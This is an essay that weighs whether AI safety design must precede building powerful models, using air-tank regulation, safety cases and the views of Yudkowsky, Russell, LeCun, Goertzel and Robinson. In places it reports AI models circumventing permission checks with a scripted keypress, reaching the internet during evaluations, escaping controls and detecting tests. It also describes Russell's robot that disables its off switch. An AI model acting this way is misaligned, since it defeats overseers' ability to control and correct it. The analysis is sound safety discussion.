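# Should safety design come before building powerful AI? Engineering comparisons and the risk that remains

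## What it means to settle safety design, and how AI systems are built now

A safety design is a developer's plan for a particular system: what the system must never do, what will prevent that, what evidence would show that the prevention works, and when to stop. Engineers make such plans for lifts, boilers and aircraft. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, make them too, but they disagree with one another and with their critics about how much of the plan has to exist before the work begins. If a developer is due to start training a model much stronger than its last one next month, what must it already have decided, and what must it already be able to show?

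The strictest view is that developers should not start building a powerful AI system until they have a complete safety design and good reason to believe it will work. Supporters of iterative deployment reply that developers learn to make these systems safe by releasing them in sequence and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. A third position relies on conditional commitments, in which developers promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, they will have specified safeguards in place before continuing work.

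### A safety design for an air tank

The parts of a safety design are easier to see in a small product, such as the steel tank of an air compressor in a car repair shop. The hazard is the compressed air, and the outcome to rule out is a burst that throws metal at people nearby. The European Union's law on pressure equipment, *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), requires the manufacturer to analyse the hazards and design the tank accordingly. The manufacturer works out the loads on the wall from pressure, temperature, corrosion and fatigue, and adds a safety margin. A relief valve or similar device keeps the pressure from staying above the permitted maximum, and a plate on the tank shows the limits.

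The evidence comes from calculation and tests. A manufacturer that uses a test programme to validate the design must define the programme beforehand, including the criteria for accepting or refusing the equipment. The finished tank then normally undergoes a proof test with water under pressure. Water stores far less energy than compressed air, so a tank that fails this test is much less likely to injure anyone. The stopping rule is that equipment that doesn't meet the criteria does not go on sale. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, member states must have unsafe equipment withdrawn if it gets through anyway.

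The directive lets a manufacturer skip the calculation and rely on experiment alone only for smaller vessels, those whose maximum pressure in bar multiplied by their volume in litres is less than 6,000. A 500-litre tank at 10 bar qualifies, with a product of 5,000, but a 1,000-litre tank at the same pressure exceeds the limit, with a product of 10,000. This rule is close to the dispute about AI, because it allows building and testing to replace prior analysis only when the stored energy is modest.

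The law also requires manufacturers to apply safeguards in a set order. They must first eliminate or reduce the hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, then protect people against what they cannot eliminate, and finally, where appropriate, tell users about the hazards that remain. For the tank, that means considering a lower pressure before relying on a valve, and fitting the valve before relying on a warning. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the same order. Its reason is that protective measures built into the product are likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

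### What "safe" means

None of these measures makes the tank free of risk. Engineers have a vocabulary for what is left.

| Term | Meaning | For the air tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Compressed air inside a steel shell |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely a burst is, and how badly it would hurt people |
| Residual risk | The risk left after all chosen safeguards are in place | The remaining danger of a burst, for instance from a flaw that the proof test missed |
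| Tolerable risk | A level of residual risk that those entitled to decide accept for the sake of a benefit | The danger that a society accepts in return for having compressed air |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The reasoning that leads from calculations and test records to "fit for workshop use at 10 bar" |

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise against using the word as a label. For example, a manufacturer should sell a "protective helmet" rather than a "safety helmet". Their definition ties the tolerable level of risk to the current values of society, and they count cost-effectiveness among the factors that help to set it. Somebody therefore has to choose the tolerable level, because a developer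 cannot find it by measurement alone.

In established industries, that choice comes before the assessment, often as a numerical limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards, and developers use them as a proxy for the probability and severity of harm. A threshold is easier to test for than a probability, but it mainly captures what a model could help bring about. It leaves out much of what determines whether the harm happens, such as who is trying to misuse the model.

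The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In safety engineering, they explain, the document is started when development begins and stays in use until the system is retired. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed focus on the moment of deployment and base the claim that the finished model is safe on tests that have not shown it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine before release, but the case for flying it rests on decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and a test flight without a crash would be a poor substitute. If they are right, a developer who starts the safety case after training has already missed some of the decisions it should cover.

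It also matters what kind of claim a safety case makes. Three kinds are easy to confuse:

- A guarantee is a claim that a specified failure cannot happen, given stated assumptions: "this tank cannot burst below 15 bar if the steel has its certified strength and has not corroded."
- An estimate gives the failure odds, the probability that a system causes a specified harm in a specified period or number of uses: "about one tank in a million will burst in a year" (an invented figure).
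- An admission of ignorance gives no odds: "we do not know how often tanks of this design burst."

The last of these is compatible with a very safe tank and with a very dangerous one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network produces outputs from examples, and when an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers now train these models.

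Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by training it further on selected examples and using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful content and tools that let it act on a computer. Developers may deploy the resulting system internally, for the company's own work, or externally, for customers. They continue to monitor and update it after deployment, and in practice the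 stages overlap.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a recent example. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published when the model is released. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. Anthropic, a leading AI company, aimed in post-training to give the model the values in a written "constitution", and it tested snapshots of the model during training. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users.

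The constitution describes the behaviour that Anthropic wants, but it is not a program that the model runs. Training adjusts billions of weights towards that behaviour, and no line of code forbids a given act, so Anthropic has to test the model to find out how it behaves. The results for this model were mixed, and Anthropic would probably not have chosen them if it could write the behaviour in directly. The model ignored explicit constraints less often than its predecessors and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model.

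This makes the engineers' order of preference harder to follow, though each step has a counterpart in AI development. Developers try to take the hazard out of the product by removing dangerous material from the training data. A filter on the finished system is a guard. Fable 5.1's extra safeguards are also guards, since the capabilities they block remain in the weights it shares with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used a warning when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners in spring 2026, urging them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. Post-training is harder to classify because it changes the product itself, as the best kind of safeguard does, but a developer can't assume the change will hold in untested situations.

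### Three meanings of "before building"

A demand that safety design come before building can mean before training, before internal use, or before release. A developer can know quite different things at each of these points.

Before training, the developer has no model to test, but it can still write down the outcomes it will not accept, list the hazards it expects, try out safeguards on older models and decide which results would make it stop. Like the tank manufacturer, it can set the criteria for a test before it has any results. Even the criteria are hard to set, because a general-purpose model may have capabilities that its developer did not foresee. Ziosi and colleagues trace the problem to risk-management frameworks in general, which treat setting objectives as an early task but also recommend continual revision. They argue that with frontier AI, it is unclear when an organisation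 knows enough to set its objectives with confidence.

Once a model exists, it can be tested, but testing has its own dangers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment then let them reach the internet. The isolation of the test environment was supposed to limit the damage if something went wrong, as water does when a tank fails its proof test.

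Anthropic had previously let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. With Claude Mythos Preview, it was worried enough by the model's abilities to first add a 24-hour review of alignment, meaning whether the model's goals and behaviour matched what its developers and users intended. Only a small group had access during the review. Staff ran about a dozen sets of checks, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company, while security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

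The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one case, the system had blocked the model from starting a second AI agent with permission checks switched off. The model started the agent with the checks on, then wrote a script that imitated a keypress to approve the agent's request. The company's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a test of a thousand responses would probably have contained none. Anthropic said the review also missed the behaviour because its automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use. It acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it began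 using them, but it judged the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

Release can come long after internal use begins, or not at all. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a still unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. By the time of release, a developer has far more evidence than it had at the start of training, some of it from real work. Even then, performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict risk in the world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Release is still the date that matters most for misuse by the public, because outsiders have no access before it, but a safety design that is ready only at release comes too late for harm that a model might do from inside the company that built it.

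## The case for settling safety design first

People who want safety design settled before building are mostly worried about one kind of harm: a system that its makers can no longer stop. For example, a model might copy its weights to computers outside the developer's reach and go on pursuing a goal that nobody chose. Authorities can take a faulty air tank off the market, but nobody could recall that model. The argument from this possibility to a rule about timing has three premises and a conclusion:

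1. A powerful enough AI system could cause an irreversible failure, a failure after which no repair or second attempt is possible.
2. Nobody can learn from an irreversible failure, because nobody gets to use the lesson.
3. Present methods do not show in advance that a system will avoid such a failure.
4. So developers must be able to show this before they build the system.

Premise 3 is an admission of ignorance and gives no odds of failure, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. The premise has support within the industry as well as among the industry's critics. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He has looked at the prospects for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task, and thinks no single current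 approach has better than even odds of success (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Several approaches together might do better, but this is far from certain.

Opponents reject different parts of the argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who debated the matter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, denies premise 1 because he doesn't expect a machine to resist its makers unless someone builds it to want power. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, seems to doubt that premise too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he called warnings from the head of Anthropic a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. But liability deters harm only if courts still function afterwards and the company can pay.

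Hardly anyone denies premise 2, since it is nearly true by definition, but supporters of iterative deployment don't think it matters much. They expect weaker systems to fail first, in similar ways and on a scale that people survive, so that developers can learn from those failures before building anything that could do irreversible harm. Supporters of conditional commitments can accept all three premises and dispute only the timing in the conclusion. They think a developer can produce the evidence in stages, completing each stage before the model reaches a specified capability.

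One can also reject the conclusion because waiting has its own dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and defend against rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that holding back is possible and less dangerous than going ahead.

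### Why a safeguard added later might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out an early version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He worried about errors that stay hidden while a system is weak. In one example, programmers train a system to bring about whatever it recognises as a human smile. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks safe. A far more powerful system might fill all the space it can reach with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, if those also fit what it learned to recognise. This is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers tested a system and those in which people use it. The main difference in this case is the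 system's own strength.

Current models can easily tell a contented person from a picture of one, so the example is dated. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that the worry was always about what a system pursues, and that a system may understand what people meant without pursuing it.

Yudkowsky also warned in the chapter that neural networks were opaque to their users and that their inventors had not designed them with the long-term safety of powerful AI in mind. He compared this with the Y2K problem, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits and cost a great deal to fix before 2000. He most feared that researchers would perfect a set of powerful techniques that could not produce a safe system, and would then have to redo decades of work. Developers did go on to build frontier models from neural networks, which they still only partly understand, so he was right about that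 much. He had little evidence on whether such networks can be made safe, since he was writing about a decade before the first large language models.

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues for designing safety in from the start. He often points out that civil engineers talk about "building bridges", not "building bridges that don't fall down". He wants AI researchers to define their work the same way, so that "AI" already means AI that benefits people and nobody treats safety as a separate speciality.

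In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the danger to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. The machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because a machine told to fetch coffee can't fetch any once it is off. An off switch added afterwards therefore works against the machine's objective, and a sufficiently clever machine would look for a way round it.

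Russell would change the machine's objective. His machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. He gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The robot is uncertain how much she would like the hotel, and assigns equal probability to every value from −40 to +60. Booking without asking is worth +10 on average. The robot can instead propose the booking and let her switch it off if she objects. She will do so in the 40% of cases where the value is below zero, and the result is then 0. In the other 60%, the booking goes ahead and is worth +30 on average. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, so the robot does better by leaving her able to switch it off, even without a rule requiring it to.

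The incentive lasts only while the robot is uncertain, because a robot that is sure the booking is worth +10 gains nothing by asking. The result also depends on the programmers correctly describing the range of possible human preferences. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examined the formal version of Russell's proposal and showed that such a robot may ignore a shutdown order if the programmers make mistakes in that description.

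Russell's design would build the safeguard into the product, as ISO/IEC prefer, but it would be hard to adopt now. Neither pre-training nor post-training gives a frontier model explicit, adjustable uncertainty about what people want. A developer due to start training next month would first have to do a good deal of research, which is roughly what Russell thinks it should do.

### How much has to come first

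People who agree that something must come before building powerful AI still disagree about how much. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most demanding position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets a different condition. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, sets a third condition.

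| Version | What has to come first | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An understanding of AI good enough to get a superintelligence right at the first attempt | Superintelligence, and research that leads towards it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Superintelligence |
| Robinson | New science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching | Models significantly more capable than those of October 2026 |

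Robinson asks for the least, but his condition applies soonest because the next model might already be significantly more capable than the last. A company could train several more generations of models before anyone agreed that it was building a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They expect this because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and because the first system strong enough to defeat humanity has to be safe at the first attempt. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch. The case for settling safety design first requires only an admission of ignorance, which is a much weaker claim than their forecast, so a reader can reject the forecast and still accept the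 case.

*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, contrasts AI companies with air traffic controllers. To show how seriously aviation takes failures, it quotes an accident report in which investigators traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in fan blade No. 13, which had been through 32,636 cycles since it was new. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has that kind of knowledge about the inside of an AI model. They also accuse the companies of carelessness, but their main claim is that under present conditions nobody could build a superintelligence safely, however cautious and rigorous they were.

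In 2008 Yudkowsky still had some hope that researchers would work out the necessary theory in time. By 2025 he and Soares wanted an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. They suggested limiting unmonitored computing power to as little as the equivalent of eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, which would affect far more than the large companies. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful AI techniques.

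The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, makes no such forecast. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The words "will be done" require more than agreement that a safe method exists, since scientists might agree on that and still doubt that the companies racing to build a superintelligence would follow it. The argument about irreversible failure supports only the demand for scientific consensus. Public buy-in concerns who is entitled to decide, and people could withhold it even from a safe system, for instance because they did not want machines to take their jobs.

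### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had inside knowledge of the approach he was attacking. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October 2026.

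David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A company that learns from failures has to have some, so the first claim is close to a truism. Robinson himself said in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots.

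His case therefore depends on the failures getting bigger. He cited incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls, and he argued that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single reactor meltdown. If each launch carried a 1% chance of such a loss (an invented figure), the chance over 12 launches would be about 11%, and improvements made after the loss would not help. The 11% figure applies only if the company gets no safer from one launch to the next, and supporters of iterative deployment would say that its purpose is to make later launches safer.

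Robinson wrote that the situation required "something much closer to perfection the first time", a phrase that Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces from Bloomberg's report. This standard applies to the organisation as a whole, and the people in it will still make ordinary errors. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where the people in charge expect mistakes. In the interview he described an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, and whose error other safeguards keep from becoming a disaster.

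Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes the two changes that Robinson considered urgent. The first is for AI companies to rely more on existing safety expertise from other fields. The second is for researchers to develop new science, before anyone creates systems significantly more capable than today's, to ensure that those systems and their successors make safe choices when nobody is looking. Only the second puts him among those who want safety design settled first, because a company could adopt an airline's checklists and keep training its models.

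Robinson told NPR he thought extra layers would not be enough, because a sandbox, the sealed software environment in which developers run a model, stops protecting anyone once the model is better at getting out than the developers are at keeping it in. From then on, safety depends on the model being disposed to do the right thing. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports his view that the industry had failed even to define alignment, let alone master it, and that models were getting better at detecting tests. If so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

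The Business Times took its headline from Robinson's statement that the time for trial and error is over, but the statement was conditional. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes its opening words, "If this is the situation". Someone who believes companies can still recover from their mistakes could agree with Robinson's reasoning without accepting his conclusion.

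OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. There was some evidence that OpenAI did slow down. In the week of the essay, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, and it had paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards.

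If OpenAI can tell how capable a model it can manage, premise 3 is false for the models it builds. The Astra decision does not settle this, because OpenAI had already built the model when the tests went badly. Stopping at that point prevents harm to the public and is more than a careless company would do, but it is still a response to a problem the company has found, which is how Robinson said OpenAI worked. OpenAI gave no method in its statement for working out before training how much capability would be too much.

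### Whether anyone could meet the demand

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a low risk of disaster rather than a guarantee of safety. The common objection that no developer could ever meet these demands assumes that they want a guarantee. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand whatever happens, and nobody would have built one if they had waited for such proof. If Anyone Builds It cites as a good example NASA's limit for crewed launches, a chance of at most 1 in 270 of killing the crew. It also cites Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist. When some of his colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Compton decided that he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. Yudkowsky and Soares even allow that air travel may be safer than it ought to be, since looser rules would make flights cheaper and draw people out of their cars, which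 are more dangerous.

They compare these limits with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. The lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit and more than 30,000 times Compton's. Amodei was giving a personal estimate, whereas NASA was setting a requirement for its engineers to meet. Still, the comparison answers the charge of perfectionism, because even a standard much looser than a guarantee of safety would forbid building at the odds Amodei gave.

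Some people say that developers can learn to make a superintelligence safe only by building systems that come close to one, and this argument is harder to answer. Christiano describes a similar hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during a period of very rapid progress. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving the problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. They suggest finding ways to make human researchers more intelligent instead, which would take much longer.

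The milder versions leave more room for learning. The Statement would let developers keep building and studying any AI short of superintelligence, and Robinson would let researchers do their new science on existing models. Compton's case offers some encouragement, because his colleagues understood the physics well enough to do the calculation before anyone set off a bomb. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI model, which is why people who want safety design settled first ask for new science, and why the wait could be long.

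Some advocates of putting safety first accept that the demand may be impossible to meet, and say that if nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe, nobody should build one. When the Statement came out, Russell described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this view, the developer must show that its system is safe, however difficult that is. The position is consistent, but it is no longer only about the order in which to do things, because it may mean never building a superintelligence.

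The case for settling safety first would be stronger if its supporters said what would count as success. An air tank manufacturer knows before it starts which tests the tank must pass. Yudkowsky and Soares offer developers no such test, and the Statement names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists. Robinson complains that the industry has not defined alignment, but this is also a problem for his own proposal, because a company that wanted to comply could not tell when it had done enough. Until someone writes the acceptance criteria, the demand is in practice a ban of unknown length, even if some supporters mean it only as a condition for building.

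## The case for improving safety while building

People who would rather build first argue that nobody has written acceptance criteria for a superintelligence because there isn't one to learn from. Air tank manufacturers know what to test for because earlier tanks have burst. On this view, engineers learn what makes a machine safe mainly by working with machines that exist, so a safety design for an unbuilt system will guard against the faults its designers imagined and miss the ones the system turns out to have.

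AI already offers an example. Anyone drawing up a safety design in 2008, when Yudkowsky was writing about smiling faces, would have been very unlikely to list the script that Anthropic's model wrote to imitate a keypress. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he had predicted the general kind of failure, in which a machine reaches its goal by a route nobody wanted. But to test or monitor for that kind of failure, a developer needs to know roughly what it looks like in practice. Developers may not learn enough even from a working system if it is too weak, as Dario Amodei says of early models.

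The other argument is that waiting also harms people. If advanced AI would cure diseases, any delay means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

### Goertzel's experiments

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building an open-source system called OpenCog, made all these points in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had helped to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. Some of the institute's followers had told him that creating a system like OpenCog without proof that it was friendly was essentially the same as killing everyone.

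The "Scary Idea" was Goertzel's name for the claim that building towards advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find the argument for it written out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them would soon go wrong.
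- Once an AI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- If that happened to an AI without a provably safe design, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He agreed that AI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but pointed out that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

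He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would apply to a mathematical computer, while a real computer obeys laws of physics that scientists may yet revise. Nobody knew how to turn "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched one design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. These are good objections to demanding a guarantee, but they are much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's more recent demand for a low risk of disaster.

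Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would use the results to develop a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world.

AI systems that help scientists now exist, but companies have built stronger models without waiting for the solid theory, which still does not exist, or for any collective decision. Goertzel's plan was therefore more cautious than the industry has been. He saw part of the danger and warned that someone might take the early systems and hastily build a superhuman one. But he did not expect the race to stop voluntarily, and he told those who wanted to hold back that they were, in effect, killing his grandmother.

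### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, makes the engineering comparison most directly. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he said that Yudkowsky imagines people switching on a superintelligence and losing control at once if they get it slightly wrong. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning. He said that anyone can think of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. He thought nobody had begun to solve this problem for superintelligence, because nobody had a good design for one.

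TIME added a note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, however, there were still engineers to study the wreckage. LeCun's comparison supports his case only if people also survive AI's early disasters and remain in charge.

LeCun proposes to make advanced AI safe by hard-wiring objectives into the system so that, by construction, it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in *Daedalus*, describes some of the machinery this would need. The system would have a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Given a target, the system would search for a sequence of actions that the world model predicts will reach it. Guardrails would be further conditions on that search.

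Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of hot oil to the table, and its shortest route passes close to a child. A guardrail rejects every plan in which the pan is predicted to come within a metre of a person, so the robot goes the long way round. Like any guarantee, this one depends on assumptions. The prediction will be wrong if the child runs in unexpectedly, and the guardrail doesn't cover the danger of the robot leaving the pan on a low table where the child can reach it later. LeCun thinks that people have exaggerated the difficulty of designing guardrails, which he compares to writing laws, but lawyers often find loopholes in laws.

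LeCun's proposal is itself a partial safety design for a system that nobody has built, so he does not object to thinking ahead. In the *Daedalus* conversation he made no argument about the timing of safety work. He had no doubt that machines would one day match humans in every domain, but he thought large language models would not reach that level and that researchers still needed a few conceptual breakthroughs. He expected people to remain the "boss" of AI systems, even those better at science than they are, much as a professor can direct a cleverer student.

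If LeCun is right that powerful AI still needs breakthroughs, a safety design written now might fit the wrong kind of machine. But lessons from today's language models may not carry over to their successors either. LeCun would presumably want developers to learn from early versions of the new kind of machine, in which case much of the learning has yet to start.

LeCun has become no more worried since then, judging by *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that building AI to proper safety standards was safer than building jets, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system won't suddenly appear, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The last point fits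 badly with one of his own criticisms of these models in *Daedalus*, that fine-tuning covers common questions but leaves a "long tail" of others, on which a system that seemed clever can suddenly look stupid. Someone trying to misuse a model will look for questions that fine-tuning didn't cover.

### The exchange with Russell

LeCun and his critics have argued for years about whether a badly chosen objective is just another design error. In 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he was worried about machines that do exactly what people ask, and that he knew of nobody who was worried about a malevolent one. He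 quoted Russell, who said that when an objective leaves something out, the system often pushes it to an extreme. For instance, software that plans deliveries to save time and fuel might send lorries down a quiet street at four in the morning because its objective doesn't include noise.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the fullest version of the argument, which took place on Facebook in 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that intelligence does not in itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person.

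For example, if the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button, although nobody gave it any wish for power or survival.

Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five:

- The robot's interest in its own survival ends when it has delivered the coffee, and people can turn it off then.
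- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards in it.
- They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine is subject to physics, and people could attack it physically.
- A second machine designed only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing resources.

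Zador added that disabling people is a poor strategy for a robot that is vulnerable to retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot could survive in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that his conclusion followed from the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid.

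Zador's force field example shows why safeguard terms are harder to write than LeCun suggested. Suppose the designers subtract 0.1 from the robot's score for disabling a person. Pressing the button is now worth 0.9, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if it can shield its switch without a penalty, it will do that instead, because shielding is worth 1. The designers can add a penalty for shields, and then another for whatever the robot tries next. Richard Mallah, who also took part, thought there were too many such caveats to add each one explicitly.

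LeCun compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He thought the warning was true but gave no reason to expect anyone to build such cars. When Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why people would build machines that did not share their values, Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was social media software that maximised clicks. LeCun, who then worked for Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped only after putting the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun considered this normal. He said that early jetliners lost their wings, early cars had no seat belts, and people correct bad side effects when they appear.

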